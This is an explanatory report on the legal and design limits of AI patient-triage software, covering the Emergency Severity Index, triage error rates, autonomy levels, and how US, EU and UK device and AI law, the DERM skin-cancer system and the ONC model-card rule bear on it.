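# Legal and design limits on AI systems that triage patients

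## What triage decides, and when software is the one deciding

Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide where and how soon clinicians see them. Nurses do it at the entrance of emergency departments, call handlers do it on advice lines, and medics do it after a train crash. According to Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, software increasingly estimates urgency too, in emergency departments, on nurse lines, and through patient portals and chatbots. That estimate can determine whether a person reaches a clinician quickly, gets advice on self-care or waits for someone to read their message.

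Some of this software is decision support, which advises a clinician who then makes the triage decision. An autonomous triage system makes a decision that takes effect before any clinician has approved it for that patient. A limit is a restriction on what such a system may do, fixed before anyone uses it on patients. Legislators, regulators, developers and deployers all set limits. The developer is the organisation that builds the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the hospital, clinic or health service that uses it. Whether a limit makes sense depends on what a triage decision does to a patient and how well people already make that decision.

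### One patient and the Emergency Severity Index

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The triage nurse answers up to four questions in a fixed order, and for the sickest patients the first or second is enough to assign a level.

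A 62-year-old woman, for example, walks in with nausea, tiredness and a dull ache in her upper abdomen. Question A is whether she needs a lifesaving intervention at once, such as help with breathing, a defibrillator or emergency drugs. If she did, she would be level 1, but she is talking and breathing comfortably, so the answer is no.

Question B is whether the situation is high-risk. Patients are assigned level 2 if they may soon deteriorate, are newly confused, or are in severe pain or distress. Possible stroke and fever during chemotherapy both qualify. The woman is alert and rates her pain at 4 out of 10, below the 7 at which a nurse should start to consider level 2. But heart trouble can cause fatigue, nausea or weakness without the classic chest pain, and the association asks nurses to pay close attention to this in women. A nurse who suspects a heart problem gets an electrocardiogram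 and assigns the woman level 2 if the trace is abnormal, while a nurse who suspects a stomach bug goes on to question C.

At this step, the nurse predicts how many different kinds of resources the patient will need. Blood tests count as one resource, however many tubes the nurse draws, and intravenous fluids count as another. Tablets and a physical examination don't count. A patient who needs no resources is level 5, one who needs one is level 4, and one who needs two or more is level 3. The nurse expects this patient to need blood tests and intravenous fluids, and so arrives at level 3.

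At question D, the nurse checks the vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has a blood oxygen reading under 92%, the nurse must reconsider the triage level. The woman's heart rate is 108, so the nurse may raise her to level 2, but the algorithm does not require it.

So two competent nurses could give this woman different levels on the same facts, and the difference would come almost entirely from how they answer question B. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy at that step at about 43%.

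Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the Index sets no maximum wait for any level. The level also should not depend on how full the department is. The association says it is dangerous, and not uncommon, for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because of crowding or short staffing. Past triage records will therefore include some levels that nurses lowered because beds were short, and a model trained to reproduce those records would learn to do the same.

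### How often people get it wrong

Under-triage is giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, such as level 3 for the woman above if she is having a heart attack. It delays that patient's treatment. Over-triage is giving a patient too high an urgency, which mostly affects other patients because it uses beds and staff they are waiting for.

Measuring either requires knowing the right triage level. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) inferred it from the care patients later received. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020, to their knowledge the largest analysis of that version of the Index. A panel of emergency physicians and nurses graded treatments by how critical they were, starting with lifesaving interventions in the first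 hour. A level 3 patient who needed a treatment from the top two grades counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or level 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resources counted as over-triaged. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without knowing the algorithm's classification, they agreed with it in 96% of cases.

By this measure, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3% (176,131 visits). The under-triage rate is low partly because few people who come to an emergency department are critically ill. Among patients who needed a treatment from the top two grades, nurses put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2, so about a third started in the middle of the queue or lower.

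Under-triage rates also differed threefold between hospitals. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, after adjustment for vital signs, illness and other factors.

These numbers need some care because they rest on hindsight that a nurse at the desk does not have. A patient who deteriorated unforeseeably an hour later could count as the nurse's mistake. The over-triage figure is probably the less reliable of the two. The nurses' handbook puts an actively suicidal patient at level 2, but if that patient then used fewer than two of the counted resources, which did not include specialist consultations, the study would record an error. Sax and colleagues suspect that about two-thirds of the under-triage had less clinical importance. They also did not track patients' later outcomes, and they studied version 4 of the Index, which the nurses' association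 has since replaced with a version that simplifies question B. Even so, the study gives the best available picture of the nurse triage that software would replace, and it shows that this triage is far from faultless.

### Three settings

All of this concerns triage in the emergency department, where the patient is physically present. Staff can take her pulse, notice an hour later that she has gone grey, and correct her triage level. The triage decision there sets her place in a queue, and the legal questions are what a hospital owes to a person who has arrived and how much of the nurse's work it may give to software.

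Remote advice, by phone or app, involves a different decision about whether the patient should come in at all, usually based only on what she says about herself. If she is wrongly told to stay at home, no nurse is there to notice. Developers seem to have responded with caution. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review of digital triage by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), found that symptom checkers for patients caught more than 90% of urgent conditions in the studies that reported a figure, but with more over-triage. The first legal question for such a program is whether it counts as a medical device, since a patient may use it with no clinician involved.

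The third setting is scarcity, as on a battlefield, after an earthquake, or in a ward with more patients than ventilators. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", and Basu notes that he extended the rule to enemy soldiers. That rule is harder to follow in a severe shortage, because the most dangerously ill may need the most care and have the least chance of surviving, so planners are tempted to favour patients who are likelier to benefit. Triage then decides who gets treatment, whereas in an emergency department it decides only who gets it sooner. Because predictions of survival bring age and disability into the decision, the legal question becomes one of discrimination. The Emergency Severity Index offers no guidance here, because its users are supposed to ignore capacity when they assign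 a level.

### From advice to delegation

Many arrangements fall between a program that displays a patient's old test results and one that runs the waiting room, and the word "autonomous" does not distinguish them well. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale, A0 to A4. The level depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a human authorises it for the particular case. Applied to the woman with nausea, the scale might look like this.

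| Level | What the software does | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies facts | Shows the nurse her medication list and last electrocardiogram |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends | Suggests level 2 and gives reasons; the nurse enters a level herself |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and waits | Fills in level 2 and drafts the order for an electrocardiogram; nothing happens until the nurse confirms both for this patient |
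| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts alone within set bounds | Assigns the level and the place in the queue itself, for adults with certain complaints and a full set of vital signs |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages over time and adapts | Follows her through the evening, requests new readings, re-sorts the queue and adjusts its own plan |

An A3 system needs a way to handle patients outside its bounds. Usually it defers, passing the patient to a clinician instead of deciding. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for an arrangement of this kind, in which the AI acts alone on a defined subset of cases and advises on the rest.

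The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. A hospital might let a system move patients up the queue by itself (A3) but only suggest moving them down (A1). That combination would be reasonable because under-triage can delay urgent care.

In Liu and Liu's classification, software begins to prepare ready-to-run actions at A2, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before those actions run. From A3, that authorisation is no longer required. An autonomous triage system, as defined above, is one at A3 or A4.

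The second boundary matters more because crossing it removes the nurse's check. Suppose the software wrongly puts the woman at level 4. At A2 the mistake reaches her only if the nurse lets it through, whereas at A3 it reaches her regardless. If nurses catch half of the software's under-triage, removing them doubles the number of such errors that take effect. If they catch none, removing them changes only who appears to be responsible. The check is therefore worth having only where it is a meaningful review, which means that a clinician assesses one patient's result before it takes effect and has the time, information and power to change it.

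At A3, delegation replaces review. A clinician or an institution hands the decision over in advance, under stated conditions. A human still approves a rule about patients in general, but that rule was written before this woman fell ill. The conditions therefore have to cover whatever a nurse would have noticed about her in particular, which is why the written record of them becomes so important.

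A hospital can also move a system from A2 to A3 without changing the software, by removing the confirmation step. The model and its error rate stay the same, so no test of the model alone could detect the change. The change can be even harder to see when the confirmation button remains but a hurried nurse presses it three hundred times a shift without reading. On paper the system is still A2, but authorisation given by reflex is hardly informed, so by Liu and Liu's wording it should not qualify.

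A 2026 scale for dentistry, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order autonomously, and recommends putting human oversight before the high-consequence step instead of adding a nominal sign-off at the end. Liu and Liu's scale is still a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that independent assessors would assign the same system to the same level, and Liu and Liu call for that test. They also regard greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could stay at A1 or A2 permanently. Most hospitals are still at those levels or below. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026), clinical systems that carry out several steps in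 a row, including triage systems, remain substantially under human supervision.

### What a good AUC leaves open

The case for moving to A3 usually begins with accuracy, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

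Ashour and colleagues pooled four studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of models that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). Because the studies differed considerably, the prediction interval is more useful to a hospital considering such a model. It gives an expected range of 0.803 to 0.922 for the AUC in a new setting. In all four studies, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.120 higher. That is a real advantage, and current models may well do better, since these are at least five years old.

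Besides ranking patients, a triage system has to decide who goes to emergency care and who waits. This requires a referral threshold, the estimated probability of an emergency above which the system refers a patient. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use.

Models with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of emergencies, depending on where the threshold is set. Suppose a model with an AUC of exactly 0.874 triages 10,000 visits, 500 of them true emergencies, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a common textbook simplification. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the emergencies, the model misses 100 and refers about 2,070 people who did not need it. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% reduces the misses to 25 but raises the unnecessary referrals to about 4,850. That is about 37 more unnecessary referrals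 for each extra emergency caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary emergency referrals count as being as bad as one missed emergency, which no measure of ranking can determine.

The second gap is in calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and the frequencies that occur. Halving every probability a model produces leaves its AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But with a threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 16% now scores 8% and waits. Ashour and colleagues found that studies across the field reported calibration poorly. Of the 14 prediction-model studies they assessed for bias, they rated one as low-risk, seven as unclear and six as high-risk, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed and validated their models.

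They project that, under assumed thresholds and rates of illness, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. No hospital has observed these effects. A separate review of 14 studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2026), found AUCs from 0.642 to 0.991 and no prospective or randomised trials. It describes the highest figure as a possible sign that the model had overfitted its data or that information about the outcome had leaked into them.

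## When triage software needs approval as a medical device

If the law treats triage software as a medical device, someone outside the company may have to examine it before the developer can sell it, even if it ranks patients well. The developer can then market it only for the use that was examined. Triage software that isn't a medical device can go on sale immediately. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom classify software differently, but in all three the classification depends heavily on what the developer says the product is for.

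### The American exemption for decision support

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its developer intends it for the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, cure or mitigation of disease. Sorting patients by urgency normally qualifies, since deciding that a woman with nausea may be having a heart attack is a step towards diagnosing her. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E). Software escapes by this route only if it meets all four conditions, which means that its developer must intend it:

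1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

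The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Act and explains how it currently interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to pursue.

Whether triage software counts as a device depends largely on how often the patient is measured. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, and software may use it and stay exempt. Hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen form a pattern, and a program that analyses them for signs of deterioration is a device. An electrocardiogram trace is also a pattern, although a clinician's written report of an abnormal rhythm is medical information. A triage program could therefore stay exempt if it used the heart rate of 108 that the nurse took from the woman with nausea, but not if it used her electrocardiogram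 trace.

When a task is critical and time-sensitive, as triage often is, the FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review the basis for a software recommendation, because there is unlikely to be enough time. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under urgency. Its list of devices includes a program that alerts staff to possible stroke or sepsis, and one that uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Neither needs to read an image itself, but both are devices because they give a specific answer to someone who must act quickly.

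The FDA has loosened its position on software that offers a single recommendation rather than a list of options. According to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version of the guidance made clear that such software was a device. The 2026 version drops that language. Where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements.

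This discretion helps developers of slower kinds of triage but does little for the emergency department. In the FDA's examples, it covers software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway for a professional to review, but not software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. It also covers long-range predictions of heart trouble, but software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device that the agency will oversee. The January 29 text replaced one issued on January 6 and deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from part of the explanation. The edit changes little, because the agency kept its objection to time-critical software under the condition on independent review and in its examples.

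### Three products under American law

A program might use a patient's age, complaint and one set of vital signs to show a triage nurse a 12% chance of an emergency. Its inputs are permissible, and a registered nurse counts as a health care professional. But the program is meant to help her decide, in perhaps two minutes, whether the patient can wait. On the FDA's reading, she cannot properly review the basis for the score, so the program is a device even though she makes the decision. The agency does not list this product, but its stroke and sepsis examples are close. A similar score for a clinician sorting a week's referrals for chronic pain could well be exempt.

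A system that sets the queue itself is harder to exempt. It replaces a professional's judgement instead of giving her a recommendation, and the exemption covers only software that supports her judgement. Slowing the system down or simplifying its inputs would not change this. Every system at A3 or A4 on Liu and Liu's scale therefore seems to fall outside the exemption. A developer might try the separate exemption for software that gives a health facility administrative support, such as appointment scheduling. That would cover a program that orders patients by arrival time, but it seems unlikely to cover one that orders them by their risk of dying.

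The third product is a chatbot that asks a person at home about her symptoms and tells her whether to go to hospital. According to the FDA, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But the FDA also says its older policies still apply, and its policy on mobile medical applications lists functions for which it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. These functions include questionnaires about signs and symptoms that recommend a type of health care facility. A chatbot could therefore meet the legal definition of a device and still reach millions of people without any review.

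It is unsettled whether a policy written for questionnaires extends to a language model that converses freely. Many general-purpose chatbots come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical use, and their developers can argue that they never intended a medical purpose. That argument weakens if the developer advertises the chatbot as a way to decide whether to go to the emergency room, because the FDA can infer the intended use from advertising and the circumstances of sale.

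Oddly, the strictest treatment goes to a score that a trained nurse can overrule with the patient in front of her, and possibly the lightest to a program advising someone who is alone. The FDA may be moving towards correcting this. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's framework, which rates devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to stay at home would rate high on both. The consultation does not change any legal duties, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that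 the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no counterpart to the American exemption. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which includes diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and prognosis, even if a clinician makes the final decision. A device's class determines who assesses it. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. For classes IIa, IIb and III, it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

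Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class for software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions belongs in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The rule covers monitoring software separately, and all other software is class I.

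Taken literally, this would put nearly all emergency triage in class III, since a wrong decision to let someone wait can kill. The official guidance, from a group of national regulators called the Medical Device Coordination Group, is more lenient. It classifies software by the patient's situation and by whether the information it provides is used to diagnose or treat, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. The international framework behind this approach mentions triage as an example of driving clinical management, which leads to class IIb for a critical condition.

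The nurse's score is therefore probably class IIb, although a cautious notified body could argue for class III based on the wording of the rule. The grid has no separate line for autonomy, which is a weakness. Still, class III becomes more likely if a system sets the queue itself, because its developer can hardly claim that it only contributes to a decision. The chatbot is a device as soon as its developer offers it for judging symptoms. It would be at least class IIa, and higher if the developer expects people with emergencies to use it.

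Some products on the European market have not been through this process. Under transitional rules, a symptom checker can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its developer self-declared it as class I before May 2021, met certain deadlines, and has not significantly changed its design or purpose. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 as part of a wider revision of the Regulation. The EU AI Act adds further duties for many of these devices.

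### The older British rules

Great Britain applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on earlier EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU Regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally treats decision support as a device when it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, so all three products would count if their developers stated a medical purpose. However, the British classification rules are less strict than the EU's. Software that does not itself allow a direct diagnosis can fall into class I, and its developer then declares conformity and registers the product with the MHRA. The same urgency score could therefore need a notified body's certificate in Ireland but no outside examination in Great Britain.

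The government said in 2022 that it would bring its classes for software closer to international practice, which would move many products into higher classes. It has since tightened the duty to monitor devices after sale, under rules in force from June 2025. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* that at a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American regulators were still discussing how to develop suitable frameworks for generative AI.

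Great Britain also accepts devices that carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU law. A developer with an EU certificate can sell there without a separate British one, so devices used for British patients have often passed the stricter European examination.

| Product, if its developer states the purpose openly | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency score shown to an emergency nurse | Device: she has no time to check the basis | Device, probably class IIb | Device, possibly class I |
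| System that sets the queue itself | Device: it replaces the nurse's judgement | Device, class IIb or III | Device, class I or IIa |
| Chatbot that advises a patient whether to go to hospital | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the requirements | Device, class IIa to III | Device, possibly class I |

### One model, several purposes

Whether software meets the condition in the table's heading can depend on what the developer sells it for. Suppose a hospital model estimates each waiting patient's chance of admission. If the developer sells it for planning beds, adding up the chances to forecast how many beds the wards will need by evening, it has a good argument that the product is administrative. If it sells the same model, with the same code, data and error rate, for deciding whom to see first, it is selling a medical device.

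This makes sense because the risk of a prediction depends on what people do with it. A 10% error in tonight's bed forecast doesn't harm patients the way a wrong place in the queue can. The FDA's paired examples of chronic and acute back pain follow the same logic. But the developer states the product's purpose, and someone else uses it. A nurse who can see the admission forecast will probably look at it when she is unsure about a patient, and the bed-planning tool is then used for triage without any regulator having reviewed it for that use.

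European law limits a developer's ability to avoid device rules through careful wording. It defines a product's intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation together, so a disclaimer in small print does not override claims in a sales brochure. A hospital that gives a device a new purpose can also take on the manufacturer's obligations. Both rules help only if someone notices that they apply. The bed-planning tool would have no certificate or clinical evaluation, and no regulator would be expecting incident reports about it.

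### What approval fixes in advance

This section uses "approval" loosely to cover several kinds of authorization. In the United States, a developer may obtain clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, use the De Novo route for a new type of device of low or moderate risk, or seek full premarket approval for the riskiest devices. In the EU, the developer obtains a certificate. Each of these decisions concerns one product with one stated purpose, which makes it a limit in the sense used here.

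The most important part is the description of the intended patients, because a system's results depend on who they are. Suppose a skin-cancer program catches 95% of cancers and correctly clears half of the harmless lesions. Among 1,000 people whom doctors have referred with a suspicious lesion, 60 may have cancer. The program finds 57 of them and raises 470 false alarms, about eight for each cancer found. In a pharmacy, where perhaps 10 in 1,000 people have cancer, a program working at the same rates finds nine or ten and raises 495 false alarms, roughly 52 for each cancer found. Evidence from the first group is therefore little help in judging whether the program is worth using in the second.

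Exclusions also define the software's scope, by naming the patients it should not be used on. A developer that tested an emergency triage model only on adults should exclude children, and if the model requires a full set of vital signs, the developer should exclude patients without one. Excluded patients will still come to the hospital, so the software itself must identify them and defer to a clinician, rather than leaving the exclusion to the manual.

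Approval also applies only to a particular version of the software. Developers retrain machine-learning models as patients, equipment and record systems change, and having to apply again for every update would encourage them to leave an ageing model in place. Since the end of 2022, American law has let developers avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

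Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the developer expects to make. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the developer will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together. Every modification must keep the device within its intended use.

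A plan for updating a triage model protects patients only if new versions have to pass the right tests. A developer might promise to retrain the model every year and release the new version only if its AUC is no lower, but that version could still miss more emergencies than the old one. A better plan would require the new version to catch at least as many emergencies as the old one at the threshold in use, both overall and in groups such as older patients, when tested on records that the developer did not use for training.

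A plan of this kind also could not ordinarily turn an A2 system, where a nurse confirms each level, into an A3 system that acts alone. The developer would need a new authorisation, because removing the nurse changes what the product is for. But device law mostly binds the company that sells the software, and does much less to constrain nurses who confirm levels without reading. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent plan, and the developer of a class III device must get its notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

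### DERM, a system certified to act alone

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the British company Skin Analytics, is an example of triage software already in use. It analyses images of skin lesions from patients whose doctors have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer, and helps determine who needs to see a dermatologist. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, records that DERM has a class III CE mark. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight.

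In the United States, DERM would not meet the first condition of the exemption because it analyses a medical image. In the EU, the highest class fits the literal wording of Rule 11, because a melanoma that the system clears by mistake can kill.

A certificate lets a developer sell a device, but a health service can still set narrower terms for its use. In May 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* recommended DERM for use in the NHS while researchers gather more evidence. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, this period is three years, and the open questions are whether the system is clinically effective and worth its cost. Daly, the founder and chief executive of Skin Analytics, explains in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that a dermatologist should review the case after DERM's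 assessment if the patient has skin of Fitzpatrick type V or VI, the two darkest on a six-point scale.

DERM thus works at two levels of autonomy in the same clinic. For most patients it can act at A3, within set bounds, but for patients with the darkest skin its output is only advice, and a dermatologist decides. The human check remains for these patients because the system is less well tested on them. They may wait longer for the dermatologist than others wait for the software, and the safeguard depends on the clinic recording skin type accurately.

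The evidence on DERM's performance is encouraging but modest. In the passage that Skin Analytics quotes, NICE judged that DERM "may be able to" identify a cancerous lesion about as accurately as teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs remotely. Teledermatology is a realistic alternative, and most of the emergency models in the previous section lack such a comparison. But NICE's wording is cautious, and two methods with similar overall accuracy could still differ in how many cancers they miss and how many false alarms they raise.

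According to NICE, the price of DERM falls to £35.90 per referral if the hospital shares later biopsy results with the company. Those results might add to the evidence by showing how often a lesion that DERM flagged turned out to be harmless. They would show much less about the cancers it missed, because patients whom the software has cleared do not usually have a biopsy. Finding those cancers means following up the people who went home, for instance through cancer registries. The listed extra cost of a review is £8.20 per referral by NHS teledermatology staff and £17 by the company's own dermatologist. At those prices, cost alone seems a weak reason to remove the human check, and the shortage of dermatologists a stronger one.

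BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* (2026) reported in June that a new version of the product, DERM Zero, had received its own class III mark for assessing skin cancer with a standard smartphone, in places such as primary care clinics and pharmacies. NICE's 2025 recommendation was for people already referred on the urgent pathway. The pharmacy arithmetic above suggests that it should not be applied automatically to customers who walk in with a mole.

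### The end of the American model card

Some triage software does not need device review, such as a tool that helps a clinician to sort non-urgent referrals. In the United States, hospitals have had another source of information about such tools when they are part of an electronic record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for these systems, which is voluntary for developers but which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool since January 2025. These cover who built and paid for it, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The California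 Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which ends the model card duty from 28 December, as the draft had proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep that work up to date. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back.

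According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for it: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that developers will have more time for what providers need, and that providers will have more products to choose from. The estimated saving is $1.55 billion, which according to Pennic is $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. This figure covers all the changes in the rule, so the cost of the model cards alone can't be worked out from it.

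A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some made what seems to be the best point against it, that the card's real readers were the committees that decide whether to buy a tool and later check whether it performs as promised, not the clinicians. If that is right, ONC's finding about clinicians is true but mostly irrelevant to the removal.

Nonalgorithmic goes further and argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum standard for tools outside the FDA's device review, which slightly overstates the case. To stay exempt, decision support must let a professional review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends that developers describe the data, the method and the validation results for that purpose. Much of the model card's content therefore remains as a condition of the exemption. But a developer that considers itself exempt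 submits nothing to the FDA, so in practice nobody checks the description unless a problem emerges.

Losing the risk-management duty may matter more than losing the model card. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to authorise treatment in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. These figures are public because the government kept records and a lawsuit led to their release. A model card would not have shown the gap, because it describes a tool as its developer built and tested it, and the gap appeared only once the software was in use.

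Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their purchase contracts, along with a duty to monitor the tool and report each version change. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms. A small rural hospital that buys whatever comes with its record system has less bargaining power and is less likely to employ staff who could do the monitoring instead.

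## Laws that require a person to take part in the decision

Laws other than those on device approval determine whether a hospital may let triage software decide about a patient without human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires someone to supervise the system, while EU data protection law usually requires someone to take part in the decision itself. In the United States, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 does not regulate the order in which patients are seen, but it requires someone to examine a patient before the hospital can send her away.

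### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some systems and puts its heaviest duties on others that it classes as high-risk. It covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that applied the Emergency Severity Index's vital-sign limits as fixed rules would probably not be covered, but a model that learned from past visits would be.

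An AI system can be high-risk under either of two provisions. Article 6(1) covers products, including medical devices, that need an outside body's assessment under their own product law. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, and point 5(d) of that annex includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave little doubt that this point covers systems that triage patients, although its clumsy wording literally refers to dispatching triage systems. Their examples include software that has no diagnostic function but prioritises patients in an emergency department, and a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is.

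In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so software that suggests level 2 to a nurse is classified as high-risk, just like software that assigns level 2 itself. The draft gives the example of a program that flags life-threatening emergency calls in a queue, which is high-risk even though the call handler makes every decision.

An exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission applies it to a display that shows a commander casualties' locations and body temperatures without ranking the casualties. Such a display would be A0 on Liu and Liu's scale. Software that ranks patients can hardly qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and automated evaluation of someone's health generally counts as profiling.

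The draft is also stricter on general-purpose chatbots than American regulators have been. If a developer presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything, and emergency triage is a foreseeable use, the European Commission would treat triage as part of the intended purpose. As under EU device law, a disclaimer would not override the marketing. A hospital could take on the developer's duties if it repurposed a tool outside point 5(d), such as one for bed planning, for triage.

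### What the Act means by oversight

The developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the provider, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document it, build in automatic logging and make it appropriately accurate. Article 14 also requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

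Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each triage decision. The article does include a rule of that kind for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where generally no one may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The lack of a similar rule for triage suggests that the omission was deliberate. Article 14 also ties the strength of oversight to the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if high autonomy were unlawful.

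An A3 system can therefore comply. Suppose the software puts the woman with nausea at level 4, and the level takes effect before a nurse looks at it. The nurse is still overseeing the system if they watch the whole queue on a screen, can see the reasons for the level, and can move the woman to level 2.

The same arrangement works much less well by phone. Staff can correct a wrong triage level while the patient is still in the waiting room, but a caller who is told to stay at home acts on that advice as soon as she hangs up. A supervisor who reads the transcript an hour later can only try to call her back. Effective oversight of remote triage therefore probably requires the software to pass doubtful cases to a clinician before it gives any advice.

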